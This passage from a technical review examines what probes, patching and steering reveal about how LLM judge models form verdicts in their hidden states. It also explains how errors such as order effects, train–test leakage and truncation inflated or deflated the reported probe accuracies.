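Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the unembedding matrix uses only the second, where a positive value means "good" and a negative value means "bad". In a middle layer, the first number already records quality. A later layer copies quality into the second number, and the last layer then strongly biases that number in favor of long texts.

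| Text | Middle layer | Later layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Good, short | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Bad, long | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Bad, short | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Right by unembedding matrix | no verdict | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Right by probe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

When the judgment is read through the unembedding matrix, it appears in the late layers and then gets worse, as in LAGER's results. A probe can read it from the middle layer onward, as in Maiya's results. Information tends to stay in the hidden state unless a later update cancels it.

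If real judges work like this, the last layer still holds the information about quality, and LAGER's profile drops at the top because the unembedding matrix no longer extracts it cleanly. The two studies can't settle this, because one used pointwise judging and the other pairwise, and they read the hidden states at different positions. A direct test would apply both methods to the same texts at the same position.

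The sudden jump of the unlabelled probes also has a simple explanation, which is that they follow the largest variance. Suppose quality contributes a variance of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four successive layers, while length contributes 2.5 at each. An unlabelled probe then sorts the pairs by length at the first two layers and by quality at the last two, although the information about quality grew steadily. Maiya and colleagues offer the same general explanation, that a labelled probe works if the feature is present at all, while an unlabelled one works only if the feature is the most prominent.

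### When the verdict becomes fixed

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether later layers use the information in a hidden state by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. If a judge's verdict flips when it receives the hidden state from a run on a different input, later layers must be using something in that state.

Researchers patched 41 judge models on pairs of answers. Patching first flipped the verdict reliably at a median of 58% of the model's depth, or about layer 19 in a 32-layer model. Reading through the unembedding matrix, with or without a learned correction, recovered the final verdict only at about 91%, or layer 29. Patching worked at an earlier layer than reading did in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The depths are approximate because they come from ten points per model and few examples.

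So the middle layers contain information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but that can't yet be decoded with the unembedding matrix. The verdict itself may not exist yet at that depth. A hidden state carries everything the last position has gathered about the two answers, so copying it may transfer only the evidence that later layers use to reach a verdict. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the verdict became fixed much later, at 90–100% of the depth.

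On the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, reading the hidden states without a trained probe gave the wrong verdict at every layer. This is evidence against the idea that the judges reached the right verdict and then lost it in the last few layers. The trained probe identified the better answers from information that no layer had turned into a right verdict. How early a judge's verdict could be flipped was also almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on it (a correlation of 0.06).

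### Removing the direction a probe found

Maiya and colleagues tested more directly whether judges use what a probe reads. They took the direction $p$ of a trained probe and removed it from the judge's hidden state $x$ at the last token while the judge answered ordinary prompts:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p$$

This operation, called vector rejection, subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $p$. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $p = (1, 1)$, the fraction is 7/2, so $x' = (-0.5, 0.5)$. After the subtraction, $x' \cdot p = 0$ for every text, so a probe with direction $p$ can no longer tell texts apart. Maiya and colleagues applied the formula after every layer and after the final normalization, which prevented later layers from restoring the information along $p$.

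They did this on MT-Bench with five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, once for the labelled probe and once for the unlabelled one. The judges' F1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, with the largest gain for Llama 3.1 70B. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the judges probably don't use these directions when they choose between two answers.

The algebra is simple at the last layer. Let $u$ be the difference between the vectors for "1" and "2" in the unembedding matrix. Leaving normalization aside, the judge prefers the first answer when $u \cdot x$ is positive, and removing $p$ changes this quantity to

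$$u \cdot x' = u \cdot x - \frac{(x \cdot p)(u \cdot p)}{p \cdot p}$$

If $p$ were close to $u$, almost none of the judge's preference would remain. The small changes in F1 suggest that the two are nearly perpendicular, so the probe and the judge weight the same hidden state very differently. However, F1 is an overall measure, so it would also stay the same if equal numbers of verdicts flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

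The test rules out less than it may seem to, for three reasons. First, other directions may carry the same information. Suppose good and bad texts differ on average by $(3, 4)$, but the second number is so noisy that the probe uses only the first, with $p = (1, 0)$. After $p$ is removed, good and bad texts still differ on average by 4 in the second number. This matters most for the labelled probes, because an unlabelled probe follows the direction of greatest difference, and removing that direction should leave less behind.

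Second, Maiya and colleagues fitted their main probes to the last layer. Earlier layers may encode the same information along a different direction, so a direction from the last layer may capture little of it at layer 15. Third, they trained the probes on hidden states at an answer already in the prompt, while the judge has to choose an answer before it is written. They suggest that a model may use different features to check a finished answer than to produce one.

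The result counts against one version of the claim that the model has already made the judgment. In that version, the verdict depends on the direction the probe found, but something like a misplaced threshold then spoils it. If that were so, removing the direction should have made the verdicts much worse. But the model could still form a judgment that it doesn't use in its answer, or it could form none and only have features from which a probe can construct one. Removing the direction would have little effect in either case.

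### One judgment for several answer formats

Some experiments do find a judgment that the model uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* starts with a common kind of contradiction. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The study traced how five models produce such answers on five tasks: grammatical acceptability, logical entailment, sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and preferences between chatbot answers. It used pairs of prompts with opposite correct ratings and looked at the connections between a model's attention heads and feedforward parts. For each connection, it estimated how much the expected score would change if the signal $S$ from the sending part came from the other prompt:

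$$\text{importance} \approx \nabla_{R}\,\text{(expected score)} \cdot (S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}})$$

where $\nabla_R$ is the gradient at the receiving part. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected score between the two prompts. Random connections recovered almost none.

The researchers then compared the connections used for ratings with those used for yes-or-no answers and other labels. They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator, which lies mostly in the middle and late layers. The parts used for only one format, mainly attention heads near the end of the model, turn the judgment into a rating or a label. Of the 17 attention heads they analyzed in Gemma-3-12B on one task, three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

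Switching off the shared part, the Latent Evaluator, destroyed the models' judgments. That alone proves little, because switching off an equally large random set of components is also very destructive. The effect on factual questions is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% with the Latent Evaluator switched off, but to 20% with random components switched off instead. In four of the five models, switching off the Latent Evaluator reduced factual accuracy less than switching off random components did, with one exception among the 20 comparisons. In Gemma-3-12B it reduced accuracy more, so judging text and recalling facts seem to share components in that model.

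The most direct test was to copy the Latent Evaluator's output from a prompt that deserved 5 out of 5 into a run that would otherwise have given a negative answer, such as "No". If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should become positive. The table gives the percentage of answers that became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
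| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost perfectly. The model answered "Yes" and never "5", so a format-specific part must have translated the judgment. In the other four models, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 cases. The paper attributes these failures to the format-specific parts, which may not accept a signal from another format, especially when there are three possible labels. But the failures could also mean that the shared part represents judgments differently in each format. The paper acknowledges this and gives evidence against it, including that steering along a single direction still changed the models' answers. Even so, the claim that one stable judgment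 is used in every format is well supported for Qwen2.5-7B and uncertain for the other four models.

The same study looked for a single direction inside the Latent Evaluator that controls the model's rating, and used it to score texts. In most cases, the Spearman correlation of these scores was within a few points of that of a probe trained on labels. On small preference datasets, where the probe overfitted, the scores did about as well as the probe and beat the prompted answers in four of five models. On reviews rated one to five stars, the expected score still did better.

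The researchers chose the direction for its effect on the model's own ratings, and it still ranked texts about as well as a direction fitted to human labels. This is some of the best evidence that a model has already made the judgment a probe reads. The method does need some labels, since the pairs of prompts had known opposite answers, but it uses them only to find inputs that the model should treat differently.

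### How an error in a summary reaches the rating

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, followed judgments of text quality in more detail through two models trained specifically for judging, Themis (built on Llama-3-8B) and Prometheus (built on Mistral-7B). They used GPT-4o to insert one error into each news summary in a set. Four kinds of error affected readability (wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and scrambled order), and four affected content (swapped names, changed numbers or dates, wrong pronouns, and negations or opposites).

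With 200 pairs for each kind of error, Vasava and Jiang copied parts of the computation from the clean run into the run with the error and measured how much of the original rating came back:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupted}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$X$ is either the expected score or a difference between two score logits. If the expected score is 4.0 for the clean summary, 3.0 for the summary with the error, and 3.4 after patching, the effect is 0.4.

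In Themis, the feedforward parts of the first few layers register the changed word at its own position. Attention heads then compare it with its surroundings or with the article. About 30% of the heads that affected the rating are in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times the share expected if they were spread evenly across layers. Attention in layers 13 to 15 carries the result to the last position, and feedforward parts in the layers above turn it into a rating. When the hidden state is read through the unembedding matrix, the five possible ratings have almost no probability until about layer 22, and the rating becomes clear at layer 26. Prometheus follows a similar path, and its rating becomes clear at layer 25. Neither layer changed on a second set of news summaries written in a much terser style.

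These results fit the two layer profiles well, though the match is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ. The information reaches the last position at 41–47% of Themis's depth, about where Maiya's labelled probes level off, and the rating becomes readable in the range where LAGER's scores are best. The last layer of Prometheus also weakens the rating that earlier layers built up, which might help explain why LAGER's agreement drops in the top layers of Mistral-7B. But the last layer of Themis strengthens the rating, and Lai and colleagues found a drop in a Llama model too.

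The original Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a judge, carries the information to the last position in the same way. Its rating becomes readable at layer 28, two layers later than in Themis, and it changed its rating for only about 39% of the summaries with errors. Training as a judge therefore seems to have strengthened a process that already existed.

The ratings do depend on the error itself. Themis settled on a rating of 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings but 4 for a wrong tense, which suggests that it judges how serious each error is. This supports the claim that the model makes a judgment of its own. It doesn't test whether the hidden states contain information missing from the rating, because Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs in which the error changed the rating. They therefore left out the errors that matter most for probes, which are those that show up in the hidden states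 but don't affect the rating.

### Steering a judge toward and away from bias

If a judge forms a sound judgment that a bias then distorts, removing the bias from the hidden states should restore the judgment. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added cues that should not affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

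Negative cues lowered the scores given by all seven judges. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, negative reviews lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, while a less favourable tone lowered it by only 0.07. Most positive cues had little effect, and some lowered the score.

For three open models, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same answer with and without a cue. From the pairs whose scores changed clearly, they computed a bias direction $v$ for each kind of cue, for example as the average difference. They then steered the judge at one layer:

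$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering with a positive $\alpha$ lowered the scores of clean answers as if the cue were there. A negative $\alpha$ brought the scores of answers with the cue back to near their original level. Random directions of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. Directions from a different kind of bias had about half the effect of the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. Part of each direction is therefore specific to its cue, and part may lower scores in general.

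That second part makes it harder to say what steering restored. Xu and colleagues measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which sorts each set of scores and averages the gaps between scores in the same position. Suppose three answers score 5, 6 and 7 before steering and 7, 6 and 5 after. The distance is zero, although the judge has reversed their ranking. Xu and colleagues did limit how much steering could disturb the ranking. But raising every score by the same amount would also do well on this measure, without undoing the cue's effect on each answer.

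They also used the bias directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. A simple classifier using the projection of each layer's hidden state onto these directions reached an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three not used in its training, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. A more flexible classifier reached 0.93 during development but only 0.75 on the new benchmarks.

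The comparison between hidden states and text favours the hidden states, because the language model that judged the text had no training examples. The new benchmarks also contained the same seven kinds of cue as the training data. Some cues lower scores far more than others, so recognizing the cue would be enough for a fairly good prediction. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline, and a kind of cue left out of training would make a harder test.

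Xu and colleagues present steering as a way to study bias and don't recommend it as a correction. They applied the reverse shift to answers they already knew had scored lower because of a cue. In practice, someone would first have to find these answers, and the same shift would presumably inflate the scores of answers without a cue.

Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make the judge more accurate either. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in each judge, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but agreement with people stayed the same. If the length bias had been masking a good judgment, removing it should have increased that agreement. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the preference for one position by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads, and heads chosen on one benchmark reduced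 it by 51% on others. Judges clearly use these directions and heads.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, took a different approach and trained the correction on human ratings. Their method changes the hidden state at one layer by a different amount for each text:

$$h'(x) = h(x) + \alpha V a(x)$$

The columns of $V$ are a few directions, and $a(x)$ sets how far to move along each. A small linear model computes $a(x)$ from the judge's hidden state and its original score logits. Training adjusts only $V$ and this linear model to match the full distribution of ratings that different people gave a text, not just their average.

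Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the distance between the distributions of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings and people's from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.83. The best method that adjusted only the judge's output probabilities reduced it to 0.377, achieving about 88% of the improvement without changing the hidden states. The correction also raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579, higher than LAGER and the other methods that leave the judge's weights unchanged.

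Before training their method, Lyu and colleagues calculated the smallest change to each hidden state that would produce the human rating, and found that a few directions accounted for most of these changes. They take this as a sign that the errors have a simple structure. Some of that simplicity is expected, because five possible scores have only four independent differences between their logits. The trained method learns its corrections from human ratings, as a labelled probe does. Its success shows that a judge's later layers can turn an adjusted hidden state into a better rating, but the adjustment may add information from the human ratings that the judge's hidden states did not already contain.

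## How probe accuracy gets inflated and how to test it

A probe's measured accuracy depends on how the researcher sets up the test, including the order of the two texts and the split between training and test data. One researcher published three versions of the same experiment, which show how large the effect can be. In the first version, a small network used a language model's hidden states to pick the human-preferred reply 95.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% in the third version, from November 2026.

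*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of conversations that differ only in the last reply. The model processed each conversation separately, with no instruction to judge it, and Kirin averaged the model's hidden states over the tokens.

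| What read the hidden states | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 4.7 million weights | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference between the two replies | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe that labels one reply at a time | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The original 95.2% was implausible because HH-RLHF's raters disagree so often that even a perfect method could match only about 75% of their choices. The corrected figures are close to the 57–62% that Galatolo and Beloucif got with probes on the same dataset.

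### The preferred reply always came first

The network in version 1 took an ordered pair of replies and gave a score $s(A,B)$, which was positive if it picked the first one. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. A rule that always picks the first reply would have scored 100% on this test.

When Kirin repeated the test for version 3, the network was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs it picked whichever reply came first. To separate this habit from any real judgment, Kirin splits the score into two parts:

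$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[s(A,B) - s(B,A)\bigr], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[s(A,B) + s(B,A)\bigr]$$

Suppose $s(A,B) = 2.0$ and $s(B,A) = 0.5$. The content part is 0.75 and the order part is 1.25. Both scores are positive, so the network picks the first reply in both orders, even though the content part favours A. Version 1's test would have counted this pair as a success whichever reply the person had preferred.

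In version 3, a pair counts as right if the content part favours the preferred reply. The table shows how this affects the network's results after each pass through the training data.

| Training pass | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Accuracy from the content part | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
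| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The peak after the second pass came entirely from the order part, and the content part has no peak. In version 1, Kirin had attributed the peak to the learning-rate schedule.

Version 1 included a check for order effects, but it could not detect a constant preference for the first reply. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the original and swapped scores. This looked good, but a constant preference adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

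Randomizing the order of the replies is not enough either. It would have given an accuracy of 57.1% after the second pass, halfway between 94.9% and 19.2%. This is lower than 64.7% because a large effect of order often outweighs the effect of content. Scoring every pair in both orders removes the effect of order from each pair but requires a second run.

### Training and test rows from the same pair

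The 84.5% for the linear probe had a different cause. Let $\Delta$ be the hidden state of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. Kirin made two rows of data from each pair, $\Delta$ with the label "first is better" and $-\Delta$ with the opposite label, and then divided the rows at random into training and test data. Many test rows were therefore mirror images of training rows. Because

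$$w \cdot (-\Delta) = -(w \cdot \Delta)$$

a probe that gets one row right automatically gets the other right too. Suppose a probe has memorized its training rows and learned nothing general, and 70% of the test rows have their mirror image in the training data. It gets those right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 85%.

The same mistake pushed the other linear probe far below chance. This probe labelled replies one at a time, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data. Partners share a conversation, so their averaged hidden states are similar, but they have opposite labels. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong, and its accuracy was 21.75%. In version 1, Kirin took this result to show that a reply has no quality of its own and that preference exists only in the comparison, but accuracy far below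 chance should be checked for errors as carefully as accuracy near 100%.

The remedy is to split the data by pair and check that no pair appears in both the training and test sets. Datasets of summaries may need to be split by article instead, because they contain several summaries of each article, and turning ratings into comparisons puts the same summary into many pairs. Maiya and colleagues fitted and tested their probes on random halves of each dataset, so some articles may appear in both halves. Any overlap could have raised the accuracy of their labelled probes within a dataset, but not in the transfer tests, which used different material. Girrbach and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing in their ranking test.

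### Truncation that removed the replies

The third fault made the results look worse. Version 2 had corrected the first two but cut every conversation to its first 384 tokens. The replies come at the end, so in long conversations the cut removed the only part that differed within a pair. Of 8,000 test pairs, 649 had identical inputs after the cut, including 34 whose texts were identical to begin with.

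For these pairs $\Delta$ was exactly zero, and so was the probe's score. Version 2 counted a pair as right only if the score was positive, so all 649 counted as errors and accuracy came to 56.5%. Accuracy was 61.5% on the pairs that still differed, or 60.6% over all pairs if a tie counts as half right. If Kirin had counted a score of zero as a success, accuracy over all pairs would have been 64.6%, 8 points higher than with ties counted as errors.

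Keeping the last 384 tokens instead of the first leaves identical inputs only in the 34 pairs whose full texts are identical. Counting identical inputs takes a line of code and would reveal the problem in any dataset where the texts differ only near the end.

### What a linear probe can't show

Kirin had also wanted to know whether preference is a property of each reply or exists only in the comparison between two. A linear probe can't answer this, even with perfect data, because its score for a pair is

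$$w \cdot (h_A - h_B) = w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B$$

A linear probe on separately computed hidden states gives each reply one score and compares two replies by subtracting their scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen when each pair brings out a different strength. The probe cannot reproduce these choices, because it would need $w \cdot h_A > w \cdot h_B > w \cdot h_C > w \cdot h_A$. It can capture only the part of people's preferences that fits a single ranking.

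Kirin's two linear probes therefore differ only in how they were trained. When both rank the same pairs, the probe trained on differences is right 61.5% of the time and the one trained on single replies 60.8%. The 63-point gap in version 1 came from the leak and from comparing accuracy on pairs with accuracy on single replies.

To test whether seeing both replies improves accuracy, Kirin trained two nonlinear networks, one that scores each reply separately and one that sees both at once. Kirin fixed the rule for interpreting the result before training either. The first network was right on 64.9% of pairs and the second on 65.6%. The difference had a 95% interval of 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counted as unresolved under that rule. In two secondary comparisons, the network that saw both replies had no advantage (−0.3 and 0.0 points).

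This limit doesn't apply in the same way to contrast pairs. The judge model processes both texts before the probe reads the model's hidden state, so the model may already have compared them. Although the probe is linear in the hidden state, the hidden state can depend on both texts in complicated ways.

### Simple rules

A probe should also beat simpler rules, including ones that need no language model. On Kirin's pairs, picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time. Picking the reply whose averaged hidden state has the larger norm is right 52.9% of the time, as is a regression that combines reply length with these norms. The linear probe beats that regression by 8.6 points, so length and norm can't explain most of its accuracy above chance.

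The same test gives a very different result on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% and Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe scores 84.6%. Their surface-confound score measures how well length predicts the human label on a benchmark, and they use it to predict where reading hidden states will help.

A probe that beats the length rule may still rely on length. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. A probe that uses only length gets all of those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A probe that judges quality might get 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right. Both are 80% accurate overall, but averaging the accuracies for the two groups gives 50% for the first probe and 80% for the second. Reporting accuracy separately for each group is therefore more informative than comparing overall accuracy with the length rule's. Kirin acknowledges that version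 3 lacks a test of this kind.

### Random labels and other representations

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. Such a probe should perform at chance on new texts. If it does better, something in the setup leaks information about the labels.

This test would have caught the leak in version 1. If Kirin had flipped a coin to decide which reply in each pair to label as preferred, the two mirrored rows would still have had opposite labels. A probe that had memorized one row would therefore have got the other right, and accuracy would have stayed well above 50%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe passed the test, with 50.7% accuracy on shuffled labels.

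To test whether a probe's accuracy depends on the judge, which random labels don't show, a researcher can train the same classifier on vectors from an ordinary text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. The researcher can also train it on hidden states from a copy of the judge with random weights. These hidden states still reflect which words a text contains, even though the copy is untrained. Only accuracy above these baselines is evidence that the judge's training contributes something.

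Li and colleagues' INSPECTOR results suggest that such baselines would be worth running. Of the 30 best-performing probes, five used one of the first three layers, where the model has done little more than look up the words and combine neighbouring ones. For example, the best probe for separating high from low semantic consistency on GSM8K used only layer 3 of Llama-3.2-1B. Either simple features of the text were enough for these tasks, or an early layer won by luck because the test sets were small.

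### Choosing the best of many settings

Luck matters more when a researcher tries many settings. INSPECTOR tries five ways of pooling the hidden states over positions, so for a model with 32 layers, the first stage alone compares 160 combinations of layer and pooling method. It then tries several sets of layers and four kinds of classifier.

Suppose that every setting has a true accuracy of 75% and that the test set has 55 texts, the average size in Li's study. The standard error is then

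$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{55}} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

If the settings' errors were independent, the best of 10 would exceed 75% by about 9 points on average, and the best of 100 by about 15. In practice, their errors are similar because the settings use the same model and texts. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the best of 100 would still score about 6.5 points too high. On a test set of 8,000 pairs, like Kirin's, the inflation would be less than 1 point.

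The remedy is to choose settings on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. Li and colleagues use cross-validation to search for settings and set aside a fifth of the texts for testing, but it's unclear from their paper whether the test texts influenced the final choice. The probes in *JudgeBreak* gained 8 points from cross-validated layer selection, but that figure is reliable only if it was measured on texts that weren't used to choose the layer.

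Other studies avoid the problem. Maiya and colleagues used the last layer in all their main experiments. Girrbach and colleagues kept the same training settings throughout and estimate that tuning them would add 1–2%. Radharapu and colleagues chose layers by their performance on validation data and averaged the results over three random splits, with little difference between the splits' results. Kirin chose the size and penalty for the nonlinear networks using a separate part of the training pairs.

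Differences of half a point in accuracy may be noise. Kirin ran the evaluator twice on a related model with the same settings and got 63.9% and 64.5%. The sign of the score changed between the runs for 311 of 8,552 pairs, possibly because of rounding errors that depend on how the computer groups the inputs. An outside reviewer found that three of the four linear probes in a draft of version 3 had stopped training too early, so their results depended on the number of processor threads.

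Testing a probe on new datasets offers some protection against all these faults, since the probe can't have memorized them and nobody chose its settings to suit them. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a stable result, because the new texts may be more difficult to judge or may shift the hidden states. Kirin's results come from one dataset and one family of models, so it is unclear how they would change on other kinds of text.

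### Giving the judge the same labels

The most common unfairness doesn't involve any error. The probe learns from labelled examples, while the prompted judge sees none. Labels teach a probe more than how to read the hidden states. They also show where raters draw the line between good and bad, how common each score is, and which qualities matter to them. A person would use such examples too. (The comparison isn't entirely one-sided, since most judges have had preference training on other data.)

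One way to make the comparison fair is to train the probe without labels. Maiya's unlabelled probes use labels only to choose the sign, and they still beat prompting in almost every case. This is the best evidence that hidden states contain a usable judgment that prompting misses. However, the models date from 2024, and none of these tests compared the probes with simple rules. The untuned version of Lai and colleagues' method, LAGER, also uses no labels, and it improved on the expected score for most models.

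The other way is to give the labels to the judge, for example by fine-tuning it on the same examples. Probes trained on labels beat fine-tuned judges in some tests and lost in others, and some of the wins were against poorly trained models. For closed models, which outsiders often can't fine-tune, an optimized prompt is a fair baseline. In *JudgeBreak*, optimizing the prompt narrowed the probes' lead on some tasks but didn't eliminate it on the hardest texts.

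A simpler option is to use the same labels to correct the judge's output probabilities. In Lyu, Do and Pergola's experiments, this correction alone achieved most of the improvement they got by also changing the hidden states. Radharapu and colleagues did not test this baseline, although they trained their probe on 4,000 labels. For Llama 8B and Llama 70B, even using those labels to set one fixed confidence for every judgment would have given better calibration than the probe on most test sets.

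In Girrbach's pairwise tests, only Prometheus gained from a probe. For Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, the probe had labels but only tied with a baseline that had none, so labels can't have given the baseline an advantage.

Those results are averages over ten benchmarks, which are more reliable here than the results for single benchmarks. The published table probably lists the benchmark scores for the probes and the 5-point scale in a different order from the rest, which doesn't affect the averages. For JudgeBench, the table shows 88% for Phi-4's probe and only 59% for its prompted score from 1 to 10. But it also shows 81% for the same model's prompted score from 1 to 5, and a coarser scale could hardly add 22 points.

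With fair baselines, the gain from probing ranges from nothing to several points for judges whose logits work well, and is larger for judges whose logits don't. The table lists the main studies that ran each test. Most studies skip several of the tests, so a large reported gain has often been checked with only one or two.

| Test | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders scored | Kirin | 94.9% with the preferred reply first, 64.7% over both orders |
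| | Maiya and colleagues | Unlabelled probes beat prompting in both orders in all but one case |
| Data split by pair or prompt | Kirin | Linear probe corrected from 84.5% to 61.5% |
| | Girrbach and colleagues | On new prompts, Phi-4's best probe ranked answers about as well as the expected score |
| Simple rules | Kirin | Longer reply 51.8%, linear probe 61.5% |
| | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Shorter answer 79.9%, probe 84.6% |
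| | Lai and colleagues | In data selection, longest answers 11.82%, tuned LAGER 12.65% |
| Random labels | Mukherjee and Sitaram | 50.7%, as expected by chance |
| New datasets | Maiya and colleagues | Unlabelled probes transferred well, labelled ones less so |
| | Li and colleagues | F1 for high against low quality fell from 80% to 46% |
| | Radharapu and colleagues | Better calibrated than stated confidence on JudgeBench, worse on RewardBench |
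| | Lai and colleagues | Weights from HelpSteer helped on other human ratings, but little on other tasks |
| Baseline with the same labels | Maiya and colleagues | Labelled probes beat lightly fine-tuned models |
| | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Beat full fine-tuning in one test, lost to LoRA in another |
| | Li and colleagues | Beat fine-tuned models that performed at or below chance |
| Optimized prompt | *JudgeBreak* | Smaller lead on some tasks, still ahead on the hardest |
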